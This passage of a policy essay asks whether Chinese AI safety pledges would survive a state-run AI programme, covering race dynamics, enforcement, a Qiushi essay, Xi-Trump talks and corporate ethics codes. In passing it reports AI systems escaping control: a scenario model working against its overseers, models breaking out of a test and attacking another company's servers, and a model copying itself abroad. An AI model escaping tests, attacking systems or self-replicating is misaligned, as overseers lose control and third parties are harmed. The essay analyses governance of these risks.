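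### Would urgency win?

The simplest prediction is that the pledges would lapse, because the companies would no longer be making the decisions and a government that had decided to take over would presumably be in a hurry.

The best-known version of this argument is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, China brings its leading developers together in one state-run zone because it is falling behind. Later, a committee of American officials and company leaders sees evidence that its best model is working against them. In one of the two endings, the committee votes to carry on because China is only months behind. Its members don't want a disaster, but they see the danger of losing the race more clearly than the danger from the model.

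Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made the argument more formally in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build an advanced AI, and each decides how much care to take, which slows it down. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the less care it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. They found that adding teams or increasing hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Information about rivals' progress can also make one more likely, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks.

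It isn't obvious what this implies for a Chinese state programme. Officials would merge Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek into one team, or at least stop them from racing each other, which should reduce the danger. But the remaining race would be between two governments much more hostile to each other than Zhipu is to Alibaba. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson raised a similar worry about a merger in the West in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). They thought merging the Western projects might ease the race among them but intensify the one with China, and on balance they opposed merging them.

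There is already some evidence of urgency among Chinese developers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialist skills within a year. Liu wrote that slowing down would not help because other companies' models would develop anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". If people feel this way about commercial competition, they may well feel it more strongly when national survival is at stake. But Liu also thinks that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, so he might be reluctant to join a secret laboratory.

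Officials don't seem inclined to slow down either. The News International quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, who calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing will not put at risk after years of catching up. China rejected the American developers' calls to slow down in September 2026, and neither government agreed to any slowdown at that month's summit.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that only a pledge would make officials careful. Officials never signed one, and if they stopped a dangerous model, they would do it out of fear, whether or not the companies' pledges had lapsed.

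### Could the state make the promises stronger?

A government can order what a company only promised, and it can give the same order to every developer at once.

Thorbecke comes close to making this case for China. She argues that Beijing is obsessed with control and has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they might threaten the party's power. Su thinks centralised authority may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the related argument that the American government would have to step in because private companies could not protect their models from foreign spies or be trusted with superintelligence.

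Zhang and colleagues make a more modest proposal, that Chinese regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks within the emergency system the country already uses for floods and epidemics. That system has four phases, from prevention and monitoring to response and recovery. Thresholds would serve as prevention, and regular tests as monitoring. The proposal builds on existing policy, since the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. It would make the Seoul promise binding while leaving the companies in charge, which is hardening at degree 1 and doesn't require state direction.

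China has backed a weak ethical rule with criminal law before. Guidelines from 2003 barred researchers from implanting embryos used in research, but had little force. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. A court sent him to prison the following year, and in 2021 a new criminal offence covering such work took effect. But He was an outsider who had embarrassed the government, whereas officials running their own AI programme would have to enforce safety rules against themselves.

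#### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest official sign that Chinese leaders might fear losing control of AI appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

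The warning is one sentence in a long essay about global governance, and it comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The remedies are also familiar: laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and safety red lines. Xi Jinping had asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) gave almost the same list on *Qiushi*'s website in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked another company's servers.

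Between the July commentary and the November essay, the description of the risk became much more alarming, but the recommendations hardly changed. The July commentary cited experts who disagreed about whether AI might escape control. The November essay stated as fact that there were already signs of AI doing so.

The essay is weak evidence for a stop rule in particular. Qing Yuan does not say where the red lines are, who would enforce them or what would happen to a model that crossed one, and in the same paragraph asks for reasonable room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan also recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would leave loss of control for later. Jacquesthibs notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.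 Still, the editors evidently stood by the warning, since *Qiushi*'s website ran it again on 27 November.

#### What Xi and Trump agreed

Three days after the essay appeared, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) describes less agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control at all times, while Trump mentions superintelligence only as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The only thing it records both sides agreeing to draw up is an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

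Xi had used similar words at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue, prevent misuse together and maintain human control. The phrase is therefore an established Chinese position, not something the Americans won in November.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said both leaders had reached a more specific agreement that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China keeps to this, it limits how a state programme could use a model, but not how capable or dangerous a model the programme could train. Neither Chinese pledge contains a similar commitment. On the day of the meeting Trump also rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects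 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and a written text from that meeting would be better evidence than anything from Shenzhen.

#### Fear of what, exactly?

Even a government obsessed with control can be careless about AI if it is confident that it already has control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up the people responsible. A government that believed this would work would invest in emergency response and feel less need for a threshold that stops development early. But a blackout in China would not stop a model that had copied itself to computers in other countries.

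Officials may also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Thorbecke wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's more immediate nightmare was humans using AI to tear society apart. That fear leads to controls on content and on access to powerful models, which the state can impose without slowing its own laboratory.

Bad news might also fail to reach national leaders. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a system that let hospitals report outbreaks directly to the national authorities. When the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials obstructed those reports, and in January 2020 police reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues. A laboratory director whose career depended on beating the Americans would have a similar reason to describe a model's odd behaviour as a minor fault.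 Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International, thinks neither the Chinese nor the American government is prepared for a real loss of control.

Opinion in Beijing could still shift. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe in the late 2000s that climate change was real and serious. It argues that AI safety also has to become a domestic priority and not a foreign demand. The comparison is hopeful, but cutting emissions also gave China new export industries and made it less dependent on imported oil, whereas stopping a leading AI model would require officials to give up something they badly want.

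### Safety work in secret

A state programme might also keep the internal safety work and abandon everything the public can see. This is an inference from how secret programmes have worked elsewhere and what Chinese companies already do. No prominent figure in the debate about China argues for it.

The Manhattan Project shows that a state programme can assess a catastrophic risk in secret. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations indicated that it could not, and in 1946 Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a longer report, which stayed secret until the 1970s. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was later quoted as saying that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. It is doubtful that the scientists used that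 number, but if they did, the project had a severe-risk assessment with a threshold and a stop rule, and the people at risk knew nothing about it.

According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. If the state took over, the same employees could keep running these tests.

The quality of the work is harder to judge. Bethe's colleagues were among the best physicists in the world and could argue freely with one another inside the fence. Zhipu reports a safety team of ten or more people, so it might have little internal practice to preserve. Without outside critics, a team can also keep using a poor test for years. Even so, this position fits the table best, because it depends only on officials keeping what is useful to them.

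### What did ethics codes change for the "national team"?

Three signatories of the Alliance Commitments, iFlytek, SenseTime and Megvii, have already been part of a milder state-directed programme. The science ministry chose them to lead state innovation platforms, as members of what the Chinese press called the "national AI team". All three supplied technology to public security bodies. Megvii and SenseTime also published ethical principles, but iFlytek has no well-known company code from those years.

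| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Human Rights Watch reports that iFlytek has supplied voice-recognition systems to police in Xinjiang and Anhui |
| November 2017 | The science ministry chooses iFlytek for speech |
| September 2018 | The ministry chooses SenseTime for computer vision |
| April 2019 | The Financial Times reports that SenseTime has sold its 51 percent stake in a Xinjiang security venture |
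| July 2019 | Megvii publishes its AI application guidelines (人工智能应用准则) |
| August 2019 | The ministry chooses Megvii for image recognition; Megvii applies to list in Hong Kong |
| October 2019 | The United States puts all three on its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang |
| 2020 | SenseTime sets up an ethics committee and publishes a white paper on sustainable AI |

Megvii's guidelines cover six subjects: legitimacy, human oversight, technical reliability and security, fairness and diversity, accountability, and data protection. SenseTime chose human-centred AI, controllable technology and sustainable development. These principles are reasonable, but they don't specify any customer or use that either company would refuse, and a police force acting under Chinese law could formally meet all of them.

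The codes probably had little effect on sales. City systems, which include surveillance, brought in nearly three-quarters of Megvii's revenue in the first half of 2019, just before and around the time it published its guidelines. SenseTime's "smart city" business still made up almost half of its revenue in the first half of 2021, a year after its white paper. Not all of that money came from the police, but a code that seriously restricted work for the authorities ought to have had a visible effect on revenue this large.

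SenseTime and Megvii partly withdrew from Xinjiang before they published their codes. SenseTime sold its stake in the security venture more than a year before the white paper. Megvii said that the region provided about 1 percent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. Both companies were looking for foreign investors and facing criticism abroad, which is a more likely explanation for the withdrawal than principles they had not yet published.

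The codes did lead to changes inside the companies, such as the ethics committees at Megvii and SenseTime. These may have improved products in ways outsiders can't see, but they are not known to have stopped a sale that the state wanted.

This supports the view that internal practice can survive while doing little to restrain the government. The test is imperfect because the state was a customer and sponsor (degrees 1 and 2), and the companies still ran themselves. They might have refused a police contract and survived, as Anthropic did after refusing the Pentagon, but a state-owned laboratory could not refuse. The harm was also different, because officials wanted the surveillance that critics objected to, whereas they do not want an AI they can't switch off. The precedent is therefore a better guide to whether limits on cyberattack or surveillance would last than to whether limits meant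 to prevent loss of control would.
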